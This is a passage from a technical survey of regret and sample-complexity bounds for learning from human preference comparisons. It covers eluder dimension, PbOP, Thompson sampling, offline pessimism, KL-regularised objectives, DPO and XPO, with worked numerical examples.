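If response 1 turns out to have reward 0, then $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ remain, and they disagree about response 2. Another 0 there leaves $f_3$ and $f_4$, which disagree about response 3. A third 0 leaves only $f_4$, so response 4 can't surprise anyone. The eluder dimension is therefore 3 for any $\epsilon$ below 1, and $n-1$ for $n$ responses. (Russo and Van Roy give $n$, which is exact if the class also contains the function that is zero everywhere.)

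This class is easy if the learner only has to predict rewards. Guessing 0 every time is wrong for only one response in $n$, and the VC dimension, a standard measure of how hard a class of yes-or-no functions is to learn from random examples, is 1. But a learner looking for the one good response among a million will show about half a million bad ones first, on average. The usual complexity measures from supervised learning therefore can't bound regret.

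In a linear class with $d$ features, at most $d$ feature vectors can be linearly independent. Allowing a tolerance $\epsilon$ adds a logarithm, so the eluder dimension is of order $d\log(1/\epsilon)$. Osband and Van Roy (2014) give the constants in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*. For 50 features, $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, and features and weights of length at most 1, their bound is about 7,100. The elliptical potential lemma, which plays the same role, gave 990 for a million rounds, so the more general approach gives a larger bound even in the linear case. For generalised linear functions, such as Bradley-Terry probabilities, the bound has another factor that depends on the link function. The eluder dimension also never exceeds the number of possible inputs, but this helps little when the inputs are texts.

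### From surprises to regret

If the bonus exceeds $\epsilon$ in some round, then two functions in the confidence set differ by more than $\epsilon$ at the new input. Both are close to the best fit on past inputs, so their squared differences on those inputs add up to at most $4\beta$.

Now divide the past inputs into separate groups, and count the groups on which the new input is $\epsilon$-dependent. Within each of these, the two functions must have accumulated a squared difference of more than $\epsilon^2$, because otherwise they would have to agree about the new input. There are therefore fewer than $4\beta/\epsilon^2$ such groups. But no group can keep growing by independent inputs beyond the eluder dimension, so in a long list of inputs with large bonuses, some input must depend on many groups. Together these facts give

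$$\#\{t\le T:\ b_t(x_t)>\epsilon\}\ \le\ \Big(\frac{4\beta}{\epsilon^2}+1\Big)\dim_E(\mathcal F,\epsilon).$$

Adding up the bonuses at all levels of $\epsilon$, Osband and Van Roy obtain a total of order $\sqrt{\beta\,\dim_E(\mathcal F,1/T)\,T}$, apart from a term that hardly grows with $T$. Since $\beta$ is proportional to the logarithm of the covering number $N$, regret is of order

$$\sqrt{\dim_E\cdot\log N\cdot T}.$$

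The covering number accounts for noise in the labels, and the eluder dimension accounts for how much exploration is needed. In a linear class, both $\dim_E$ and $\log N$ are of order $d$, up to logarithms, which recovers the $d\sqrt T$ rate.

### PbOP: learning preferences and transitions together

Chen and colleagues apply these tools to whole trajectories in an algorithm called Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP). In each of $T$ episodes, the learner runs two policies for $H$ steps each and receives one label. It must learn both how likely a person is to prefer one trajectory to another and how actions change the state. The theorem assumes that the preference function and the transition model each belong to a known class.

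Instead of a reward, Chen and colleagues assume there is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Wang, Liu and Jin point out in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that such a policy always exists if policies can be random. For instance, if people's preferences among three responses form a symmetric cycle, choosing one of the three at random wins exactly half the time against any of them. Regret is the total amount by which this policy's chance of beating each chosen policy exceeds one half.

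For preferences, which are the simpler part, PbOP fits a function $\hat f$ to past labels by least squares and builds a confidence set around it. The preference bonus for two trajectories is the most that any two functions in the set differ in their predictions for that pair.

Transitions are harder because a model predicts a distribution over next states. PbOP uses value-targeted regression, which replaces the next state with a number. A function $V$ gives every state a value between 0 and 1, and the regression compares the average value that a model predicts with the value of the observed next state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, $V$ would be the learner's estimate of future reward. PbOP has no reward to estimate, so it uses the $V$ on which the plausible models disagree most. The transition bonus for an action in a state is the greatest distance between the next-state distributions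 that any two plausible models predict, and a trajectory's bonus is the sum over its steps.

PbOP next decides which policies could still be the best. It keeps a policy $\pi$ if, for every rival $\pi_0$,

$$\mathbb E\big[\hat f(\tau,\tau_0)+b^{\mathrm{pref}}(\tau,\tau_0)+b^{\mathrm{trans}}(\tau)+b^{\mathrm{trans}}(\tau_0)\big]\ \ge\ \tfrac12,$$

where $\tau$ and $\tau_0$ are trajectories of $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ in the estimated transition model. A policy fails only if some rival beats it by more than the uncertainty can explain. Among the policies that pass, PbOP runs the two with the largest expected total bonus.

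The regret argument is the same as for MaxInP, with win probabilities in place of rewards. Theorem 4.1 adds up the bonuses and gives regret of order

$$\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{trans}}\,HT\log(N_{\mathrm{trans}}/\delta)}+\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{pref}}\,T\log(N_{\mathrm{pref}}/\delta)},$$

up to logarithms. Here $d_{\mathrm{trans}}$ and $d_{\mathrm{pref}}$ are the eluder dimensions of the two classes at precision $1/T$, and $N_{\mathrm{trans}}$ and $N_{\mathrm{pref}}$ are their covering numbers. The numbers of states, actions and policies don't appear.

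### The linear case and the missing factor

Suppose the preference probability is linear in known features of the two trajectories, and the probability of each next state is linear in known features of the state, the action and the next state. Writing $d_1$ for the number of transition features and $d_2$ for the number of preference features, the theorem gives regret of order

$$d_1\sqrt{HT}+d_2\sqrt T.$$

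In the earlier example with 1,000 states, 10 actions, 10 steps and a million rounds, the bound's largest term for unknown transitions was about 700 million. With 50 transition features, the corresponding term is about 158,000. To get this improvement, the learner must know features in which the environment's behaviour is linear, as well as features for people's preferences.

Chen and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has regret of order at least $d_1\sqrt T+d_2\sqrt T$ on some linear problem. They start from a setting in which a person gives each trajectory a rating of 0 or 1. A learner can turn two ratings into a comparison by preferring the higher one and flipping a coin if they are equal. If the trajectories receive a 1 with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, then $\tau_1$ wins with probability

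$$\frac{1+p_1-p_2}{2},$$

which is linear whenever the rating probabilities are linear. An algorithm that did better with comparisons would therefore also do better with ratings, and a lower bound for ratings rules that out.

The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt H$ in the transition term, which is about 3 for ten steps and 32 for a thousand. Chen and colleagues conjecture that their upper bound is loose and that concentration inequalities that account for variance could improve it.

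Confidence sets for comparisons and value-targeted regression can also handle unreliable labels. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study $M$ sources of labels. Each source's preference probabilities may deviate from the ideal ones by at most $\omega$ in total over $T$ episodes. Their algorithm uses both techniques and has regret of order $\sqrt{T/M}+\omega$, and they prove that no algorithm can have a better rate. With a million episodes, four sources and $\omega=100$, this is 600, ignoring constants. Treating the labels as correct could cause regret as large as $\omega\sqrt T$, or 100,000. But a source that is off by one percentage point in every episode reaches $\omega=10{,}000$, so a constant bias still causes regret that grows in proportion to $T$.

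### Why PbOP can't be run

PbOP must compare each policy with every other to apply its test. Policies may depend on everything that has happened so far, so even tiny problems have too many to list. Pacchiano and colleagues limit how much this weakens the statistical guarantee by considering only policies that are optimal for some possible trajectory score. The logarithm of the number of policies needed to approximate this set is polynomial in the size of the problem, but the number itself can be exponential.

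Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids such a search with dynamic programming, which finds the best action at the last step and works backwards. This requires an objective that is a sum over steps. PbOP's preference bonus generally isn't, because it depends on two whole trajectories. Computing even one bonus also requires a hard search if the class is complicated.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

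A learner can use an existing algorithm that takes numerical rewards to learn from comparisons. Wang, Liu and Jin place an interface between that algorithm and the person making the comparisons. The interface keeps a confidence set of reward functions and one fixed trajectory $\tau_0$. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory $\tau$, the interface checks whether the functions in the set agree on $r(\tau)-r(\tau_0)$ to within $2\epsilon_0$. If they do, it returns one of their values without consulting the person. Otherwise, the person compares $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ many times. The interface then uses the link function to convert the fraction of wins into a reward difference, and removes functions that don't fit it.

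Every request that reaches the person is a surprise in the sense of the eluder dimension, so the number of trajectories that need labels is at most that dimension. Call it $\bar d$. The number of comparisons is of order

$$\frac{\bar d^{\,2}}{\gamma^2\epsilon_0^2},$$

up to logarithms, where $\gamma$ is the curvature constant. The number of episodes is the same as for the original algorithm with true rewards, provided that algorithm tolerates small errors in the rewards. If there are few states and actions and people compare single actions, a standard algorithm meets this condition and runs in polynomial time.

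The interface relies on independent answers to the same question. With $\bar d=50$, $\epsilon_0=0.1$, $\gamma=0.197$ and $\delta=0.05$, it requires about 890,000 comparisons of each uncertain trajectory with $\tau_0$, ignoring constants. One person would be unlikely to give independent answers to so many repetitions. Wang, Liu and Jin raise a similar doubt about placing several copies of the same two items in one ranking.

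The learner must also know the link function. Suppose outcome A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 90.3% of the time. The logistic link explains these numbers with rewards of 0.85, 0 and $-1.39$. Wang, Liu and Jin construct another link that explains them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and $-0.3$. Now consider a gamble that gives A with probability 0.61 and C with probability 0.39. It is slightly worse than getting B for certain under the logistic link and slightly better under the other, and more comparisons of the three outcomes couldn't settle the matter. (The published proof has the two probabilities the other way round, which would make B better in both cases.)

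The interface learns rewards only relative to $\tau_0$, so it has to allow for an unknown constant. Its eluder dimension $\bar d$ is therefore that of the class of all functions $r+c$, where $r$ is a candidate reward and $c$ is a constant. For a linear class, this adds one feature that always equals 1, so $d$ becomes $d+1$. For a general class, the bound is

$$\dim_E(\bar{\mathcal R},\epsilon)\ \le\ \frac{216H}{\epsilon}\,\dim_E(\mathcal R,\epsilon/2)^{1.5},$$

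where $\bar{\mathcal R}$ is the class with the constants added. An eluder dimension of 50 can then become 760,000 when $H=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, and the number of comparisons grows with its square. This is only an upper bound, and a class that already contains the shifted functions pays nothing. But it shows how much the simple subtraction of features helps in the linear case.

For comparisons of whole trajectories, Wang, Liu and Jin also modify an existing algorithm directly, building its confidence set from the likelihood of the labels. The number of comparisons then grows in proportion to $\bar d$ rather than roughly to its cube. But the number now depends on how hard the transitions are to learn, and the algorithm has to search for the most optimistic combination of policy, reward and transition model.

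Reductions of this kind don't work in every setting. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (2024) considers rewards that depend on internal states the learner can't fully observe. There, a naive reduction that leaves the numerical-reward algorithm unchanged always fails, and the paper gives one that modifies the algorithm itself.

### Random draws instead of searches

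Thompson sampling, also known as posterior sampling, avoids the search for the most optimistic function. For a general class, the learner starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the candidate functions, and updates it with the data. It then draws one function at random from the updated distribution and acts on it.

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize via Posterior Sampling*, explain why this can inherit the guarantees of confidence sets. Let $U_t(a)$ be any upper bound on the value of action $a$ that one could compute from past data. If the prior is correct, then given those data, the best action $a^\star$ and the chosen action $a_t$ have the same distribution, so $U_t(a^\star)$ and $U_t(a_t)$ have the same average. Therefore

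$$\mathbb E\big[f^\star(a^\star)-f^\star(a_t)\big]=\mathbb E\big[U_t(a_t)-f^\star(a_t)\big]+\mathbb E\big[f^\star(a^\star)-U_t(a^\star)\big].$$

If the upper bound is valid, the last term is at most zero, and the other term is at most the width of the confidence set at the chosen action. The learner never has to compute $U_t$, so the proof can use the best confidence sets available. However, the result bounds only Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over problems drawn from the prior, so it doesn't guarantee low regret on every individual problem.

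A random draw can greatly reduce computation. When the function is linear and the actions are defined by linear inequalities, choosing the most optimistic action using an ellipsoidal confidence set is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. With a random draw, the learner only solves a linear program, which is routine.

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, use randomness to make dynamic programming possible again. Their algorithm PR-LSVI assumes a linear Markov decision process, in which rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in known features of the state and action. It estimates the reward weights from trajectory comparisons and then adds Gaussian noise, with more noise in directions that the data cover poorly. For any noisy weight vector $\tilde w$,

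$$\Big\langle\tilde w,\ \sum_{h=1}^H\phi(s_h,a_h)\Big\rangle=\sum_{h=1}^H\langle\tilde w,\phi(s_h,a_h)\rangle.$$

Unlike a bonus based on the length of the summed feature vector, the noisy reward is still a sum over steps. The algorithm also adds noise to its estimates of future value, plans backwards, and compares the resulting policy with the one from the previous round. With the logistic link and finitely many actions, every step of the algorithm takes polynomial time.

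PR-LSVI also requests a label only if the reward gap between the two trajectories varies enough across random draws of the reward weights. If the threshold is $T^{-\beta'}$ with $\beta'$ at most $\tfrac12$, regret grows like $T^{1-\beta'}$ and the number of labels like $T^{2\beta'}$. An existing lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve this trade-off's dependence on $T$. For regret of order $\sqrt T$, the guarantee allows a label in every round.

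The dependence on other quantities is much worse. With $\Gamma=\sqrt{1/\gamma+B^2}$, the regret bound at this threshold contains the terms

$$d^3H^{5/2}\,\Gamma\sqrt T+d^{17/2}H^{11/2}\,\Gamma^3.$$

For 50 features, ten steps and a million rounds, the term that grows with $T$ is about 40 billion even before multiplying by $\Gamma$, and the constant term is about $9\times10^{19}$ before multiplying by $\Gamma^3$. The theorem shows that learning and computation can both be polynomial, but its bound is too large to be informative at any realistic scale.

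For general classes, Wu and Sun use Thompson sampling. The learner draws a reward function and a transition model, plans with them, and again compares the new policy with the previous one. Because comparisons don't determine the reward of each step, the proof uses the eluder dimension of the class of reward differences between two trajectories. It uses a variant of this dimension that is never larger than the usual one. When rewards are linear, these differences are also linear in $d$ features. The bound on Bayesian regret grows like $\sqrt T$ and is proportional to the eluder dimension rather than its square root, so the reward term becomes $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ in the linear case. The learner needs a correct prior and exact draws, but existing practical methods only approximate the draws.

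Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, estimate the value of each action directly instead of sampling a separate transition model. They use the Bellman eluder dimension $d_{\mathrm{BE}}$, which counts how many times the gap between an action's estimated value and its reward plus the estimated value of what follows can be large on new data despite being small on earlier data. Regret is of order $H\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{BE}}T}$, times factors that depend on the link function and the size of the function class.

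Besides realizability, this result requires the class to be complete, meaning that computing an action's value from any member's estimate of the next step's value gives another function in the class. The class must also contain the averages of functions that arise from updating the prior. Adding these averages keeps a linear class linear, but Feng and Fu note that a finite class may grow to as many as $2^T$ functions, one for each possible sequence of labels. In that case, the logarithm of the class's size is proportional to $T$, so the regret bound grows linearly in $T$ and is vacuous. The main analysis also assumes that the transitions are known, though Feng and Fu argue that estimating them would not change the leading term. Drawing from the posterior remains the computational bottleneck.

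### A dimension for compared trajectories

In *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL* (2026), Mao, Fan and colleagues replace these measures with one designed for trajectory comparisons.

Mao and colleagues argue that earlier analyses don't fully capture the combination of two difficulties: each label applies to a whole trajectory, and it shows only which of two trajectories is better. Their dual episodic eluder dimension accounts for both. They use it to prove regret of order $\sqrt T$ under general function approximation for Recursive Trajectory-based Preference Q-Learning, an algorithm that learns action values from comparisons.

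For linear Markov decision processes, the new dimension is of order $dH$, and the regret is of order

$$dH\sqrt T\,\max\big(H^{3/2},\,1/\kappa\big),$$

up to logarithms, where $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on the problem. As long as $1/\kappa$ is below $H^{3/2}$, which is about 32 for ten steps, it doesn't affect the bound. With 50 features, ten steps and a million rounds, the bound is then about 16 million, compared with 40 billion for the growing term in PR-LSVI's bound. The comparison is rough, because both figures leave out constants and the two results may scale rewards differently. The framework also recovers the best known regret bounds for dueling bandits and for reinforcement learning with one numerical reward per trajectory. These are guarantees about regret, and they don't by themselves establish that the algorithm runs in polynomial time, as Wu and Sun proved for PR-LSVI.

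## What do data coverage and KL regularisation offer instead?

Guarantees based on exploration bonuses require a class with a small eluder dimension. Another kind of guarantee depends instead on how well the comparisons cover the behaviour of a good policy, and on the logarithm of the size of the class. A penalty for moving away from a reference policy makes coverage easier because it keeps the best policy close to one the learner can already sample from. The learner may not need an exploration bonus if this penalty is strong, but the bounds for learners without a bonus grow exponentially as the penalty weakens.

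### Coverage for a general class

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends pessimism from linear rewards to any class of reward functions over trajectories. Its algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is close to the maximum, then returns the policy with the highest worst-case value over those functions. It measures each policy against a reference distribution $\mu$ of trajectories, which plays the role of the reference vector $v$ in the linear case.

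For a candidate reward $r$, let

$$\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')=\big[r^\star(\tau)-r^\star(\tau')\big]-\big[r(\tau)-r(\tau')\big]$$

be its error on the reward difference between two trajectories. The coverage coefficient of a target policy $\pi$ is

$$C=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r}\frac{\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi,\,\tau'\sim\mu}\big[\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

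The numerator is how much $r$ underestimates the target policy's value, and the denominator is $r$'s typical error on pairs like those in the data. The coefficient is small if every function that fits the data also gives the target policy roughly the right value.

As in the linear proof, the suboptimality is at most the amount by which the worst function in the confidence set underrates the target policy, which is at most $C$ times that function's error on the data. Maximum likelihood keeps the error on the data small, so

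$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ \frac C\gamma\sqrt{\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $N$ is the size of the class, or a covering number if the class is infinite, and $\lesssim$ leaves out a universal constant. With a million candidate functions, 10,000 comparisons, $\gamma=0.197$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.21 when $C=1$ and 2.1 when $C=10$.

For a linear class, $C$ is at most the coverage term of Zhu and colleagues by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, so the theorem recovers their guarantee up to logarithmic factors. If the class contains every possible function, $C$ can be as large as the square root of the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the target policy and its frequency in the data. A policy that always gives a response making up 1% of the data then has a coefficient of up to 10, and one that gives a response missing from the data has an infinite coefficient.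 In the earlier problem with four responses, the learner could evaluate the best response without any comparisons involving it only because the linear class tied its reward to those of the others.

If the target policy is the reference distribution, the coefficient is zero. The learner therefore does at least as well as the reference, however poor the data, as long as the confidence set contains the true reward.

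Zhan and colleagues also handle unknown transitions, which add a similar term with its own coverage coefficient. For comparisons of single actions, they partly answer the problem Zhu and colleagues left open. The greedy policy is good enough if the data cover the states that the best policy visits, the comparisons include a wide enough range of actions, and near-ties between the best action and the others are rare. The confidence set is hard to search, so for practical use they replace it with a penalty on rewards that fit the data poorly.

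### The best policy in closed form

Many developers train a language model to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before RLHF. The objective is

$$J_\kappa(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,r(x,a)-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)},$$

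where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi_r(a\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\kappa}}{Z_r(x)},\qquad Z_r(x)=\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\kappa}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,a)=\kappa\log\frac{\pi_r(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}+\kappa\log Z_r(x).$$

Putting this into the objective gives

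$$J_\kappa(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\big[\kappa\log Z_r(x)-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)\big].$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi=\pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the best policy.

If one response's reward is exactly 1 higher than every other response's, the formula multiplies its odds under the reference policy by $e^{1/\kappa}$. A response with a reference probability of 50% rises to 73% when $\kappa=1$ and to 99.995% when $\kappa=0.1$. A response with a reference probability of one in a million rises to only 2.2% when $\kappa=0.1$, but to 99.8% when $\kappa=0.05$.

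Applying the formula to every reward in a class produces a class of policies. Two rewards give the same policy exactly when they differ only by a constant for each prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) relies on this correspondence when it replaces the reward in the logistic loss with $\kappa\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Assuming that the policy class contains the best policy is then equivalent to assuming that the reward class contains the true reward, up to such a constant.

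A linear reward gives a log-linear policy,

$$\pi_w(a\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\langle w,\phi(x,a)\rangle/\kappa\big).$$

The learner still estimates $d$ weights. The reference policy can be any neural network, since it stays fixed, but the correction to it must be linear in known features.

### The linear analysis with a KL penalty

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse this objective for linear rewards. With fixed data, they fit the weights by maximum likelihood and apply pessimism in one of two ways. The learner can subtract a penalty from each policy's value, based on the uncertainty of its average features, as Zhu and colleagues do. Or it can subtract a penalty from the reward of each response and then apply the closed form. If $V=\lambda I+\sum_iz_iz_i^\top$ and $\beta$ is of order $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/\gamma^2+\lambda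 B^2}$, the shortfall relative to any policy $\pi$ in the class is at most

$$2\beta\,\big\|\mathbb E[\phi(x,a)]-v\big\|_{V^{-1}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad 2\beta\,\mathbb E\,\big\|\phi(x,a)-v\big\|_{V^{-1}}-\kappa\,\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi),$$

respectively, with expectations over prompts and the responses of $\pi$. The first uncertainty term is never larger than the second, because deviations in opposite directions cancel inside the norm. But a developer can put the penalised reward of each response into ordinary reinforcement learning code, which is much harder to do with a penalty on the whole policy.

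Both bounds shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ under good coverage, the same rate as without the KL penalty.

When the learner can collect new comparisons, Xiong and colleagues use two policies. The main policy is the best one according to the current estimate. The second, called the enhancer, produces responses whose features differ from the main policy's in the most uncertain direction, subject to a limit on how far it moves from the main policy. The enhancer can explore freely within that limit because only the main policy's quality counts. If earlier data already cover the best policy and the reference policy well, the enhancer can be the reference policy.

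Xiong and colleagues explain that, for a general class of rewards, the uncertainty of a new pair becomes the largest ratio of two candidate rewards' disagreement on that pair to their total disagreement on past pairs. As with the earlier bonuses for general classes, the learner has to search for the two rewards that maximise this ratio, and the bound requires an eluder-type condition.

### Exploratory Preference Optimization

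Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, add exploration to DPO without computing this ratio. They first show that online DPO, in which the learner repeatedly draws two responses from its current policy, obtains a label and refits, can fail without added exploration. If a prompt has only two responses and $\kappa$ is below about 0.087, then for some reference policy, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces over $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\kappa)}$ rounds falls short of the best by at least $1/8$. At $\kappa=0.01$, that is about 134,000 rounds. This happens because the reference policy gives the better response so little probability that the learner never draws it in those rounds.

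Their algorithm, XPO, draws one response from the current policy and one, $\tilde a_i$, from the reference policy. It then chooses the next policy by minimising

$$\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde a_i\mid x_i)\;+\;\text{(the DPO loss on all comparisons so far)},$$

where $\alpha>0$ sets the amount of exploration. The new term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy tends to produce, so other responses become more likely.

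The closed form explains why this is optimism. If a policy corresponds to the reward $\hat r$, then

$$\log\pi(\tilde a\mid x)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde a\mid x)-\frac1\kappa\big[\kappa\log Z_{\hat r}(x)-\hat r(x,\tilde a)\big].$$

Here $\kappa\log Z_{\hat r}(x)$ is the best value attainable on the prompt if $\hat r$ were the true reward. Averaged over reference responses, the bracket equals the largest possible improvement under $\hat r$ on the reference policy's average reward. Minimising the new term therefore favours rewards under which this improvement is large, while the DPO loss penalises rewards that contradict the labels. If the true improvement is smaller, the policy produces responses that reveal the error.

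The guarantee depends on coverability, which measures how well the best possible data distribution would cover every policy in the class:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)=\inf_{\mu}\ \sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \sup_\tau\frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)},$$

where $d^\pi(\tau)$ is the probability of a trajectory, including its prompt, under $\pi$. The learner doesn't need to know the best $\mu$ or have data from it. For single responses, the definition simplifies to

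$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)=\mathbb E_x\sum_a\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\pi(a\mid x).$$

With two possible responses to each prompt, coverability is at most 2 whatever the reference policy. If every policy in the class chooses among the same 20 responses to each prompt, coverability is at most 20. But if, for each possible response, the class contains a policy that puts nearly all its probability on that response, coverability is close to the number of possible responses.

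If the class contains the best policy and no policy's log-probability ratio to the reference exceeds $V_{\max}/\kappa$ in size, the best policy found in $T$ rounds falls short of the optimum by order

$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)}{T}},$$

up to a factor of $\log T$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest total reward. Coverability limits how often a new policy can depend on responses that earlier policies rarely produced. The bound has no factor of $e^{1/\kappa}$, so the learner can use a very small $\kappa$ and obtain a guarantee for the reward without the penalty. Value-incentivized preference optimization uses a similar bonus, but Xie and colleagues report that its guarantee depends exponentially on the KL parameter.

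The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the minimum. The DPO loss is convex for log-linear policies, because $Z$ cancels when the learner compares two responses. In the exploration term, $Z$ remains and makes the objective non-convex unless $\kappa$ is large. The learner can still run gradient descent, but it is not guaranteed to reach the minimum.

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with three rounds of training and labels from a preference model. On two chat benchmarks, XPO's final scores were higher than those of iterative DPO in the same setup, at 29.4 against 27.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 against 24.9 on Arena-Hard. They caution that changing the random seed can move the chat win rates by three to four points, so these gains could be due to chance. On grade-school mathematics, XPO scored 76.0 and iterative DPO 72.9.

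### Faster rates, and when no bonus is needed

In the closed form, the loss of any policy relative to the best one is exactly $\kappa\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{r^\star})$. If the learner uses the best policy for an estimated reward $\hat r$, Taylor's theorem turns this into

$$J_\kappa(\pi_{r^\star})-J_\kappa(\pi_{\hat r})=\frac1{2\kappa}\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[\hat r(x,a)-r^\star(x,a)\big],$$

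where $\pi'$ is the best policy for some weighted average of the two rewards at each prompt. The loss depends on the square of the reward error. Since that error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the loss can shrink like $1/n$, and reaching a loss of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of comparisons of order $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

The improvement requires reward errors that are small compared with $\kappa$. If the reward error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula gives a loss of 0.005 when $\kappa=1$. When $\kappa=0.01$, it gives 0.5, which is worse than the 0.2 from an ordinary bound when no error exceeds 0.1.

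In their work on greedy sampling, Wu and colleagues credit the first results of this kind to earlier papers that used optimism or pessimism. They show that neither is necessary. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the closed form implies

$$e^{-1/\kappa}\le\frac{\pi_r(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}\le e^{1/\kappa}$$

for every candidate reward. No candidate policy can favour a response that the reference policy almost never gives, so samples from the reference policy provide information about all of them.

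Their online algorithm draws one response from the policy that is best for the current estimate and one from the reference policy. Its regret under the Bradley-Terry model is of order

$$e^{1/\kappa}\,\dim_E\,\log(NT/\delta),$$

where $\dim_E$ is a version of the eluder dimension for reward differences and $N$ is the number of candidate rewards. This counts only the first response's policy and includes the KL penalty in the objective. With $\dim_E=50$, a million candidates, a million rounds and $\delta=0.05$, it is about 4,200 when $\kappa=1$. When $\kappa=0.1$, it is about 34 million, which guarantees nothing.

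The theorem for fixed data does not depend on the eluder dimension, but it requires the comparisons to cover pairs of responses from the reference policy. With perfect coverage, the same million candidates and $\delta=0.05$, reaching a loss of 0.01 takes about 200,000 comparisons when $\kappa=1$ and $1.3\times10^{14}$ when $\kappa=0.1$.

A learner therefore doesn't need a bonus when the penalty is strong compared with the range of rewards, because good policies then give only responses that the reference policy already gives fairly often. The failure of online DPO at small $\kappa$ suggests that the exponential factor isn't just a weakness of the proof. Wu and colleagues also simulated linear rewards with five features and six responses. The regret of greedy sampling was slightly higher than that of optimism and grew at a similar rate, but they used $\kappa=1$, where the factor $e^{1/\kappa}$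 is only 2.7.

The fast rates don't require a reward. Wu and colleagues prove similar bounds for general preferences, where the learner seeks a policy that does best against its strongest opponent. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, replace the general class with a formula that uses known features of each response:

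$$P(a\text{ beats }b\mid x)=\sigma\big(\phi(x,a)^\top\Theta\,\phi(x,b)\big),\qquad\Theta^\top=-\Theta.$$

The analysis also allows other links. The unknown matrix $\Theta$ can describe cycles. With two features and $\Theta=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$, three responses whose feature vectors have length 1 and are spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability about 70% under the logistic link.

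They also replace the KL penalty with any strongly convex one, meaning a penalty whose curvature stays above a positive constant. With such a penalty, a small change in the estimated preferences moves the optimal policy at most in proportion. The loss is roughly the estimation error times the distance the policy moves, so it is again of the order of the squared error. The result covers many $f$-divergences, a family of measures of the difference between two distributions that includes KL. It applies to the chi-squared divergence but not to total variation, which grows linearly with the difference and so lacks the required curvature.

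If the available features cover every direction, as measured by a constant $C_{\min}$, greedy sampling has regret of order

$$\min\left\{\frac{d^4(\log T)^2}{\kappa\,C_{\min}},\ \frac{d^2\sqrt T}{\sqrt{C_{\min}}}\right\}.$$

The regret bound has no factor of $e^{1/\kappa}$, but it grows steeply with $d$. With 50 features and both constants equal to 1, the logarithmic bound becomes the smaller of the two only after about 4.5 trillion rounds. For problems with many features, Lee and colleagues analyse a learner that explores first and then commits to one policy. When $\Theta$ has low rank, its regret is of order $\sqrt{T/\kappa}$ and depends on $C_{\min}$, but has no separate power of $d$.

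### When people judge only whole trajectories

A comparison of two trajectories doesn't show which steps made one better. Suppose a task requires a choice between $a_1$ and $a_2$, then between $b_1$ and $b_2$, and people compare only $(a_1,b_2)$ with $(a_2,b_1)$. If $a_1$ and $b_1$ are worth $\tfrac12$ each and the other choices are worth nothing, both trajectories have a total reward of $\tfrac12$. The same is true if $a_2$ and $b_2$ are the valuable choices. In both cases, each label is equally likely to favour either trajectory, but the best trajectory in one case is the worst in the other. Scores for individual steps would distinguish the two cases, since every choice appears in one of the two compared trajectories.

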